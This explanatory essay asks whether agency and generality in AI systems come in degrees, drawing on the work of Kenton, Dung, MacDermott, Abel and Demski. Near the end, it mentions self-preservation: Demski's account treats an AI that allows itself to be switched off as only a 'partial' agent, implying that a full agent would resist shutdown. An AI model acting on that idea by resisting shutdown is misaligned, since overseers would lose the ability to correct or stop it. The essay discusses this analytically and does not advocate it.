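# Partially general agents: whether agency and generality come in degrees

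## What "general", "agent" and "partial" mean

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcome. A general agent can pursue many different goals in many different settings. A chess program has one goal and one setting, while an ideal agent could pursue any goal in any setting. A partially general agent lies between these two, handling many goals or domains but falling short of full generality in its breadth, the length of its plans or its ability to learn new things. Some researchers hold the binary thesis, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, while others think that both generality and agency come in degrees. Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

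Four systems illustrate the range. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches a heater on or off. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations and played the move that scored best. A mouse finds food, hides from predators and can learn its way through a maze unlike anything its ancestors met. A language model with tools and memory is a neural network like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, connected to software that lets it run programs, use a web browser and keep notes between sessions.

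### Agency, generality and capability

"Agent" is the hardest of the three terms to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no accepted definition. OpenAI describes them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition covers language models that direct their own process and tool use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make breadth part of the definition by saying that an AI agent acts on goals "across multiple domains". That makes it awkward to ask how narrow an agent can be, although they also rate some very narrow ones.

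Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a leaner definition that leaves out breadth. In *Discovering Agents*, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. The mouse goes right, but if the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had enough trials to find out, it would go left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as any valve, but it does nothing new if someone widens the pipe. The thermostat is a borderline case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. By this test the thermostat alone is not an agent,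 but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built a different device had they known how the heater would work.

A system's agency in this sense, its generality (how many things it can do) and its capability (how hard those things are) can vary independently.

Agency and capability are separate properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does something biologists had failed to do for decades. Chai and Railton (2026) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people do not usually count it as an agent, because it takes no action other than predicting. Their opposite case is the larva of a sponge, an agent that can do very little. It has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle.

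Agency and generality can also vary independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty has some agency but does only one job. A bare chatbot is general but has little agency. It can translate, advise and write code, but Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that such a model starts only when someone sends it a prompt and can affect the world only through a person who reads the output.

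Deep Blue played chess better than any human but could not play draughts, so it combined high capability with low generality. A system could also have wide generality and low capability. This possibility is easy to miss because, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) observes, researchers have only one example of general intelligence to study, the human one, and so tend to confuse "general" with "about as clever as a person". But besides whatever makes it general, the human brain has evolved abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting other people. A mind without those abilities might be worse than a human at almost everything and still be able to learn a far wider variety of subjects than a chimpanzee can. It would be a general intelligence weaker than ours, and it need not resemble an impaired human. There is no agreed example of such a mind, but its possibility means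 that "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" are different ideas, even if they turn out to arrive together.

Scholars disagree about whether generality is part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count it as one of agency's four dimensions, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Dung lists five dimensions, and generality is not among them. Keeping generality and agency separate seems better here, because otherwise nobody could ask whether one can grow without the other.

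### Learning and planning across domains

General intelligence can be described as the ability to learn how things work in many different domains, combined with the ability to make plans that span several of them at once. This description is more useful than a list of tasks, which does not explain why some minds can do so many of them.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plans only over legal Go moves and has no way to learn about anything else. It is superb at steering toward a winning position, but it cannot telephone Lee at night so that he plays badly the next day. Such a call could serve its goal, because the outcome of a real game depends partly on how well the opponent slept. To find this plan, a system would have to learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when they are tired, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and that certain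 internet services can place a call. It would need all of these facts together, since someone who understood telephones perfectly but knew nothing of sleep would see no reason to dial.

The example also shows the difference between what a system knows and what it can learn. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends judging generality by learning. No human is born knowing how to build a moon rocket, and our ancestors never needed one, so the ability must come from a capacity to learn about new domains. Mice have some of this capacity, since they can learn mazes, but less than humans do. Judging by skill alone can mislead, because a big enough collection of Deep Blues would look broad. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice,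 designers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but generalises to almost nothing beyond them.

Whether a system counts as general, or as an agent, can depend on whether we mean the trained program or the procedure that trained it. The AlphaGo that played Lee could play only Go, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that a variant of the algorithm behind it later broke records in chess, and that the same algorithm did very well at Atari video games. The learning procedure was more general than any one program it produced. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a finished policy that no longer learns will usually fail their test for agency, while the training process that produced it may pass.

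Language models with memory make the boundary harder to draw. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), a language model investigates business software whose rules it does not know. It picks a record, changes a field, and looks for changes that it did not make itself. If editing the quantity on an order line also alters the total, it writes down a rule that links the two. Together, the rules form a world model, which predicts what will follow from each action in each state. The language model is never retrained, so everything the agent learns is in the written rules. The system as a whole therefore learns, even though the network does not change. Claims that language models "cannot learn after training" need to distinguish between the two, though keeping notes may well be a poorer way of learning than changing the network.

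### Three ways to be partial

The simplest way for an agent to be only partially general is to cover fewer domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality in six levels, from no ability in any domain, through a single speciality and a family of related tasks such as board games, to the full range of human cognitive work. They place the Waymo self-driving car at the level of related tasks, since it reads traffic, plans routes and obeys the rules of the road, which are all parts of driving. A system may cover few domains because it knows little or because it cannot learn more, and only the second limit is permanent.

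Agents also differ in how well they plan. For Dung, an agent scores higher on planning the further ahead it can look and the better it can make decisions that depend on one another. Even the lowest score requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system has learned to take steps because of what they make possible later. Breadth does not guarantee skill at planning. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations may be able to discuss law, cooking and chemistry but unable to complete a week-long project. Memory helps with such projects, which is one reason the same language model can be a different sort of agent when it has a notebook.

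A system can also pursue its goal weakly, which is a shortfall in agency more than in generality. *Agency from a causal perspective* cites content recommenders and satellite navigation as systems that are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive to preserve themselves. A navigation device finds a new route after a wrong turn but does nothing to stop the driver from switching it off, even though it cannot guide anyone to the destination once it is off. The essay proposes coherence as a measure, meaning how similar the system's goal is from one decision to the next, and adds that more intelligent systems are not necessarily more coherent.

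A system can fall short in generality or agency without falling short in both. Deep Blue only played chess, but within a game it looked many moves ahead and every move served the same goal. A language model with tools may cover hundreds of subjects but drift from its task after an hour.

### What "comes in degrees" could mean

People who say that agency or generality comes in degrees, and people who deny it, may have any of four pictures in mind.

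One kind of property is strictly yes-or-no. A whole number is either even or odd, and never slightly even. Dung's account starts from a similar distinction, on which a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent and scores zero on the other dimensions. He puts the pocket calculator in this group, since saying that it "wants" the right answer doesn't help anybody predict what it will do. A chess engine does count as goal-directed, because saying "it is trying to capture the queen" helps predict its moves.

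A threshold property is also yes-or-no, but it appears when some continuous quantity passes a certain value, as water boils when it gets hot enough. People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether something has the property, because they can set the threshold in different places. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that generally intelligent machines already exist "by reasonable standards". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that even human intelligence is truly general, and *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes a test that humans would fail, which is to predict what a randomly chosen complicated Turing machine (an abstract computer)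 will do. If "general" means good at every task of that sort, nobody qualifies, but if it means about as broad as a person, people do and perhaps some software does too.

Others place generality on a single scale with no special point on it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) rejects the binary picture in favour of "a scale of generality", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores systems between 0 and 1 by the breadth of cognitive functions they can replicate, with a separate score for how closely their performance matches a human's. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that generality "admits of degrees", while conceding that there is no mature formal theory of what the degrees measure. A single scale lets us compare any two systems, but it can hide how they differ. A system that handles language but not vision might get the same score as one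 that handles vision but not language.

That worry leads to the last picture, a profile on several scales. Chai and Railton describe each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy. Under Dung's rule for comparing agents, A has more agency than B if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. If A is higher on one dimension and B on another, there is no answer to which has more agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, which run from 0 to 5 on each scale, can be used to test this rule. Their "efficacy" scale measures how much a system can change its surroundings, and gives more weight to the physical world than to simulations.

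| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools outranks both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car outranks AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs have no order, even with only four systems and four rough scales. The car rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and neither the car nor AlphaGo can be ranked against ChatGPT-3.5. The ratings are judgements from 2025 about models that are now old, and another assessor might well change one or two of them. They do show that tools can matter as much as the network behind them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model's profile changes when developers give it new tools or more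 memory.

What counts as a "partially general agent" depends on how generality is understood. If generality is strictly yes-or-no, there are no such agents, only narrow systems and general ones that are ignorant or slow. If it is a threshold property, partially general agents have some of the underlying quantity but not enough to reach the threshold. If it is a position on a single scale, nearly everything is partially general, including humans. If it is a profile across several dimensions, two agents can both be partially general without either being more general than the other.

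### Performance and mechanism

Even if many systems take many tests and their scores spread smoothly from low to high, this does not show that generality is a matter of degree. Scores can vary gradually even when whatever produces them is either present or absent.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Suppose we score each of them on the share of all possible trips across town that she can make. Alice's score rises smoothly as she memorises more routes, and with enough patience she can reach 50%. If Beth has learned the map of only half the town, she can make only the trips that begin and end in that half, which is about a quarter of the total. Alice is then well ahead, and no gap in the scale suggests that the two are doing different things. The difference shows when a street closes, because Alice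 loses every route that used it, while Beth can work out a detour from the map she already has.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between habitual and goal-directed control. Under habitual control, as Dung describes it, an animal has learned which actions tend to pay off in which situations and repeats them. Under goal-directed control, it represents the outcome of an action separately from how good that outcome is, and combines the two when it chooses. Both kinds of mouse may press a lever for food equally often, so experimenters tell them apart by making the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. The goal-directed mouse then stops pressing, while the habitual mouse continues for a while.

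None of this proves that mechanisms fall into two classes. Alice might notice that two of her routes cross and join them, which would give her part of a map. A sharp difference in mechanism also doesn't settle whether generality is all or nothing, since Beth's method is very different from Alice's and she still knows only half of one town. A smooth curve of test scores therefore cannot refute the binary thesis, but anyone defending it has to say which mechanism makes the difference and why having it should make an agent capable in every domain at once.

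## Whether agency is a yes-or-no property

Most textbook definitions of "agent" give a yes-or-no answer, but their requirements differ widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven of them. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be regarded as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat qualifies, since it has a thermometer and a switch. So does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, if reading the moves that an operator types in counts as perception. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a stricter definition, which requires agentic systems to take actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because its designers specified everything it does in a single rule. Deep Blue is harder to classify,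 since its engineers wrote the program but could not have predicted what it would play on move thirty.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of a spectrum of agency in AI to a 1995 paper by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. Under their weak notion of agency, an agent runs on its own, deals with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative. Their stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. But these are two yes-or-no tests, one stricter than the other, and a spectrum needs a quantity that can take values in between.

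### Predicting a system by its goals

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of beliefs and desires on predictability, which comes in degrees. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is being "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance.

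*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola instead of some other path, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by a rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the room near the setting", and both lead to the same predictions. The intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from beliefs and goals, suits a game-playing computer well. An opponent could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves from its circuits, but anyone who knew chess could predict that it would take an undefended queen.

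A way of predicting can be more or less useful, so on this view agency comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a cut-off. Usefulness also depends on who is predicting. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue's program and enough computing power could predict its moves by running the copy, without considering its goals. It would be odd if Deep Blue stopped being an agent for that person alone. Dung avoids this result by saying that goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour. We notice these patterns by taking the intentional stance, but they exist whether or not anyone takes it.

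### The probability of being an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows a table of reactions, such as "wall ahead: turn right". If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis covers many possible tables or goals, and the observer averages over them to find how probable the recorded actions would be. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

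$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{actions}\mid\text{device})}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could react only to the contents of the square ahead and to its own last move, which still allows about 100 trillion different tables. In the results below, a lower score means the hypothesis predicted the moves better, and the difference between the scores gives the odds.

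| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | hundreds of millions to 1 for device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

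The probability expresses how confident an observer should be that a system is an agent, not how much agency it has, so a system with a probability of 0.5 is not half an agent. In the table, the triangle that dawdled on its way to the blue balloon has odds about a hundred times better than the one that went straight to its target. This is reasonable as a statement about evidence, since a long journey to a balloon that is hard to reach gives the observer more to go on, but it makes no sense as a ranking of agency, because the direct route is the better example of pursuing a goal. Similarly, a doctor who thinks there is a 50% chance of a fracture does not think the bone is half broken, and more X-rays will push the probability toward 0 or 1 without changing the bone.

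Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described either as an agent or as a device that just reacts to its inputs, and that there is no hidden truth about which it really is. They take the probability to express how much sense it makes for a particular observer to call the system an agent. Even so, the probability is not a degree of agency, because it depends on how long the observer has been watching. For the thermostat, neither description is much simpler than the other, so a probability near 0.5 would mean that the two descriptions are tied. For Deep Blue, the agent description should be much more probable, since "it wants to win at chess" is short and any table of its reactions to chess positions would be enormous.

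That last verdict depends on what counts as a device. If any computer program counts, one possible device is a program that works out the best action for the goal and takes it. The device hypothesis can then make the same predictions as the agent hypothesis with a fixed amount of extra code, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can never exceed the length of that code. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which puts programs like this one at a greater disadvantage.

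Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. When a system makes only a single either-or choice, its behaviour can be described so briefly that mentioning a goal cannot shorten the description. And because the method considers only what a system actually did, it may classify a rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent that blocks water.

### Whether the system would adapt

Their own test counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Applying the test requires experiments as well as observation. The mouse on the ice slides the wrong way one time in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Aiming right therefore wins the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and aiming left wins it 30% of the time. The figures swap if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten. They also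 swap if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that had learned this would aim left, even though the cheese is usually on the right.

The same experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that the cheese was its goal and its position only a means of getting it.

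The test gives a yes-or-no answer because a system passes if even one suitable change alters its policy. A small change may not alter it. If the cheese is on the right only six times in ten, aiming right still gives the best chance of getting it, at 55%, so a sensible mouse keeps aiming right. Speed doesn't matter either, because the experimenter measures the policy after learning has finished, so a mouse that adapts in three trials and one that needs three thousand both pass. But adaptation varies in speed and effectiveness, and *Agency from a causal perspective* treats both as matters of degree. The test therefore divides a continuum at zero, counting any system that adapts at all as an agent.

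The thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with its designers. More surprisingly, so does Deep Blue. Its engineers built in the rules of chess, and it used them to work out the consequences of its moves. If the organisers had announced that checkmate would now lose the game, Deep Blue would have kept trying to checkmate Kasparov, while its engineers would have rewritten the program. A different program that read the rules from a file before each game could pass. The test therefore separates systems that can take in new information about the consequences of their actions from systems that cannot, which has little to do with how far ahead they look. This difference is important, but most people have a different one in mind when they call Deep Blue more of an agent than a thermostat.

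### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with the earlier *Discovering Agents*, but proposes a measure that comes in degrees. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is based on Dennett's idea and measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, compared with guessing at random.

To calculate it, the researcher first picks out the system's decisions and a utility function, which says how good each outcome is. A goal alone does not tell us how competently the system pursues it, so the next step is to build a model of behaviour for every level of success the system could reach. Each model achieves its level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, in order to add no further assumptions ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). The researcher then finds the model that best predicts the system's real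 behaviour and subtracts the score for blind guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \text{what the system observes})-\log\frac{1}{k_D}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's policy, U is the utility function, π′ ranges over the models, D ranges over the decisions, and k_D is the number of options at decision D. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over what the system actually does. MEG is 0 for a system that acts at random. Its maximum is the sum of log k_D over the decisions, which a system reaches by following the one policy that is best for the goal.

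"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of another mouse, this time without ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the model that predicts it best does so with probability 0.8. That model's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50 in natural logarithms. Guessing scores log ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, so the 80% mouse scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because such reliable avoidance is very unlikely to be accidental.

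They also ran tests in a simulated grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it a square too far. As they made more of its moves random, its MEG fell from 2.4 when one move in ten was random to 0.5 at four in ten and almost nothing at six in ten. So for a fixed task, MEG is lower when an agent pursues its goal less skilfully. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the best possible policy's MEG dropped from 37.8 to 16.8, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal.

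The thermostat's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which goal is chosen. If a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, a thermostat that always switches the heater correctly scores 0.69 per decision, the maximum, for the goal of keeping the room comfortable. If its switch jams in the "on" position, it is right only half the time, no better than chance, and its score for comfort falls to 0. But the jammed thermostat scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping the heater running. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that any policy without randomness has the highest possible goal-directedness toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative.

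Comparing different systems is harder still. A chess position offers around thirty legal moves, so Deep Blue could score at most about 3.4 per move, or 136 in a forty-move game. A thermostat choosing every minute could reach almost 1,000 in a day. If we divide each score by its maximum, a working thermostat scores a perfect 1 and Deep Blue, which lost games, almost certainly scores less. Neither calculation supports the common view that Deep Blue is more of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables gives about a policy's goal-directedness. It therefore gives a degree of goal-directedness within a task, but not a common scale for all systems.

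MEG also reflects only the situations that a system normally meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. Kenton and colleagues' test does better here because it involves changing the environment, but it requires the researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning facts about how the world works, such as the slipperiness of the ice. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same mouse can be modelled with or without that label, and that the test identifies an agent only when the label is there.

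### Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize from difficulties like these in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that an observer makes before examining the system.

1. An agent needs four things: a boundary between itself and its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of the goal. They take this list largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors. A system that lacks any of the four is not an agent.
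2. Most systems have several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the world.
3. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own method.
4. Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To set aside silly goals, we need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and the choice of principle is arbitrary.
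5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that maps situations to actions gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes.
6. Since each of the four depends on a frame, so does agency.

The claims about individual conditions are well supported. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions using rewards predicted by a "critic". They find two agents with different goals when the model includes all the variables, but only one in a coarser model of the same system. In another of Orseau and colleagues' mazes, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. For these same moves, the agent hypothesis easily beat the device hypothesis when their model of an agent allowed changes of mind (30.3 against 64.5, where lower is better), but lost when it did not (92.1 against 64.5).

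Abel and colleagues conclude that the agency of any system is relative, but their premises are about what holds in some, many or nearly all cases. It also doesn't follow that the answer for a given system will vary from frame to frame. A woman planning a holiday, for example, counts as an agent whether we draw the boundary at her skin or include her phone, model her in fine or coarse detail, and prefer simple explanations or accurate ones. Only a peculiar frame gives a different answer, such as one on which no change of behaviour ever counts as adapting. The thermostat's status does change between ordinary frames. Deep Blue's does too, because IBM's engineers adjusted the program between games, and a boundary that includes them encloses a system that learns from its defeats.

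The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary also needs more defence. A choice can be necessary without being arbitrary, and Abel and colleagues suggest that we might prefer frames with more predictive or explanatory power. Chai and Railton give a similar reason for preferring some frames. A grain of sand in a current might trace the same path as a sponge larva, but the larva uses outside information and its own energy to reach a place where it can settle. A frame that treats the two alike leaves out a real difference in what would happen if the current changed. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work, so we don't yet know how many frames a good definition would allow.

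If agency depends on the frame of reference, that undermines the idea of a single correct list of agents, but it doesn't follow that agency comes in degrees. Whether a lamp is to the left of a sofa depends on where you stand, but from any one place the answer is yes or no. Abel and colleagues note that the four-part definition is binary, though they leave room for a version that isn't.

### Agency as a profile

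Accounts that describe agency as a profile don't reduce it to a single number. Dung argues that the concept serves too many purposes for one scale to cover them all. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, can plan and reflect as well as anyone, but she can change very little around her without help. It would be wrong to deny that she is an agent, and misleading to say that she has, say, 80% of the usual amount of agency. In Dung's terms, she scores high on every dimension except efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.

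Deep Blue is well ahead of the thermostat on Dung's dimension of goal-directedness, because it kept track of where each move would lead and how good the result would be, and combined the two when it chose. The thermostat has one fixed reaction. But the thermostat is ahead on efficacy, since it heats a real room by itself, while Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces. Deep Blue scores nothing on planning, because Dung counts planning toward agency only if the system has learned which steps are useful for later ones, and programmers had supplied Deep Blue with its method of looking ahead. Neither machine has intentionality, his fifth dimension, because neither can reflect on its reasons. Since each is ahead on one dimension, there is no answer to which has more agency overall.

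Neither Deep Blue nor the thermostat would rank above the other even if the learning requirement were moved from planning to autonomy, where Dung also rewards learning. Someone could argue for the move on the grounds that a machine that searches many moves ahead is obviously planning. Deep Blue would then score high on planning, but the thermostat would still score higher on efficacy.

Profiles still leave some yes-or-no questions. Dung requires an agent to have at least some goal-directedness, and for several dimensions he sets separate conditions for a minimal and a high level. Minimal autonomy, for example, means starting to act without a prompt, while high autonomy means relying more on what the system has learned than on what its designer built in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system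 can act only as its principal, the person or group in charge of it, dictates. They want several levels because regulators who treat all agents alike will be too strict with some and too lax with others. For that purpose, it matters little whether autonomy is continuous or rises in steps.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

If two people agree about everything a system does and would do but disagree about whether it is an agent, they disagree about what the word "agent" means. A thermostat, for example, is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition but not under Kenton and colleagues'. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about what the thermostat will do when the window opens, when the switch jams or when someone rewires the heater.

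Some of the dispute between philosophers and computer scientists is also of this kind. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about the two fields, Facal (2026) observes that AI researchers often use "agent" without implying subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. A philosopher who takes the word to imply these can therefore deny that a coding assistant is an agent without contradicting an engineer who calls it one.

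Other disagreements are partly about facts. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency. What counts as "genuine" may be a matter of definition, but one of their reasons is that the systems operate within the rigid boundaries of objectives programmed in advance, which is a claim about how the systems work. Chai and Railton think it is increasingly out of date to say that algorithms can only give back what people put into them. They cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found entirely new sequences of moves. But they also say that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, and that the systems choose only the sub-goals and plans, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.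 They could test how far a system's sub-goals can drift from the objective its designers gave it.

Whether a particular trained system adapts is also a factual question. A policy that no longer learns usually will not adapt, but a language model that keeps notes might. Researchers can check by changing what one of the model's tools does, letting the model see the results, and recording whether it changes its approach. People who disagree about the word "agent" should still be able to agree on the test's outcome.

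The most important factual question is whether the capacities that make up agency tend to occur together. Chai and Railton think that capacities such as representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning form a connected group, in which each makes the others more useful, and that agents may fall into clusters. If nearly every system had either most of these capacities or almost none, there would be a natural place to draw the line, and a yes-or-no concept would work well even though each capacity came in degrees. Animals fit this pattern to some extent. According to Dung, every living thing, even a bacterium, has at least a minimal form of goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy. But engineers have built machines that have one without another. A thermostat acts on the world with hardly any goal-directedness, Deep Blue pursued a goal but needed a person to move its pieces, and a bare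 chatbot can discuss any plan but does nothing until prompted.

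## Agents that pursue goals only in part

A thermostat or a bare chatbot falls short of full agency because it lacks some ability, but other agents have the abilities they need and leave some unused. Someone who badly wants to win a chess tournament could put a sleeping pill in her rival's coffee, but nearly all players only look for good moves. The AI researcher Abram Demski named this kind of shortfall in *Partial Agency* (2019). In his sense, a full agent uses every path that leads from its actions to its goal, while a partial agent optimises along some of these paths and disregards the others, even when they would work.

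Demski counts an AI system that lets people switch it off as a partial agent, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Another of his examples is causal decision theory, a rule for rational choice that counts only what an action causes and ignores what the action reveals to anyone who has predicted it. Ordinary wanting is also partial, because when the world doesn't match our preferences, we try to change the world, although changing our preferences would close the gap just as well.

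### The myopic agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It usually tries to maximise

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where r_t is the reward at the present step. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, explain, only r_t is left and the agent is myopic, meaning that it takes whatever pays best now.

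Suppose a carpenter earns £1 a day with blunt tools and £4 with sharp ones. She can stop early to sharpen her tools for tomorrow, but this costs her £1 of today's earnings, and the tools stay sharp for only one day.

| | Sharpens today | Works on |
|---|---|---|
| Tools sharp this morning | £3 | £4 |
| Tools blunt this morning | £0 | £1 |

A myopic carpenter never sharpens her tools, because working without sharpening always earns her £1 more that day. If she starts with sharp tools, she earns £4 on the first day and £1 on each of the next nine, for a total of £13. A carpenter who values all ten days equally sharpens her tools on each of the first nine days, earning £3 a day, and skips sharpening on the last day to earn £4, for a total of £31. For a carpenter between these extremes, who values £1 tomorrow as much as γ pounds today, sharpening costs £1 now and brings a benefit worth 3γ pounds.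 She starts sharpening once γ exceeds one third, so a gradual increase in far-sightedness produces an abrupt change in behaviour.

The myopic carpenter may know that her tools will be blunt in the morning, but she gives that no weight. Farquhar and colleagues make the difference precise by saying that an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has this incentive for every present and future state and reward, while a myopic one has it only for the present ones.

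But we could also call the carpenter a full agent whose goal is to earn as much as possible today. Demski concedes that myopia may be "just a time-preference, nothing special" and that his concept is "probably confused". The carpenter's behaviour fits either description, so whether an agent is partial depends on which goal we attribute to it.

### Blocking one path of influence

His next case is harder to explain away like this. Engineers train a neural network by calculating its gradient, which shows how a slight change to each of its internal settings would affect its score. They can leave one path out of the calculation with an instruction called a stop-gradient. The network then improves as if it had no influence along that path.

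Demski finds the same structure in the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory. A player's strategy affects her payoff through what she does and also through what the other players expect her to do. In equilibrium, she does as well as she can with those expectations held fixed:

$$x=\arg\max_{y}\,U(y,x)$$

Here U is her payoff, y is the strategy she might play and x is the strategy the others expect.

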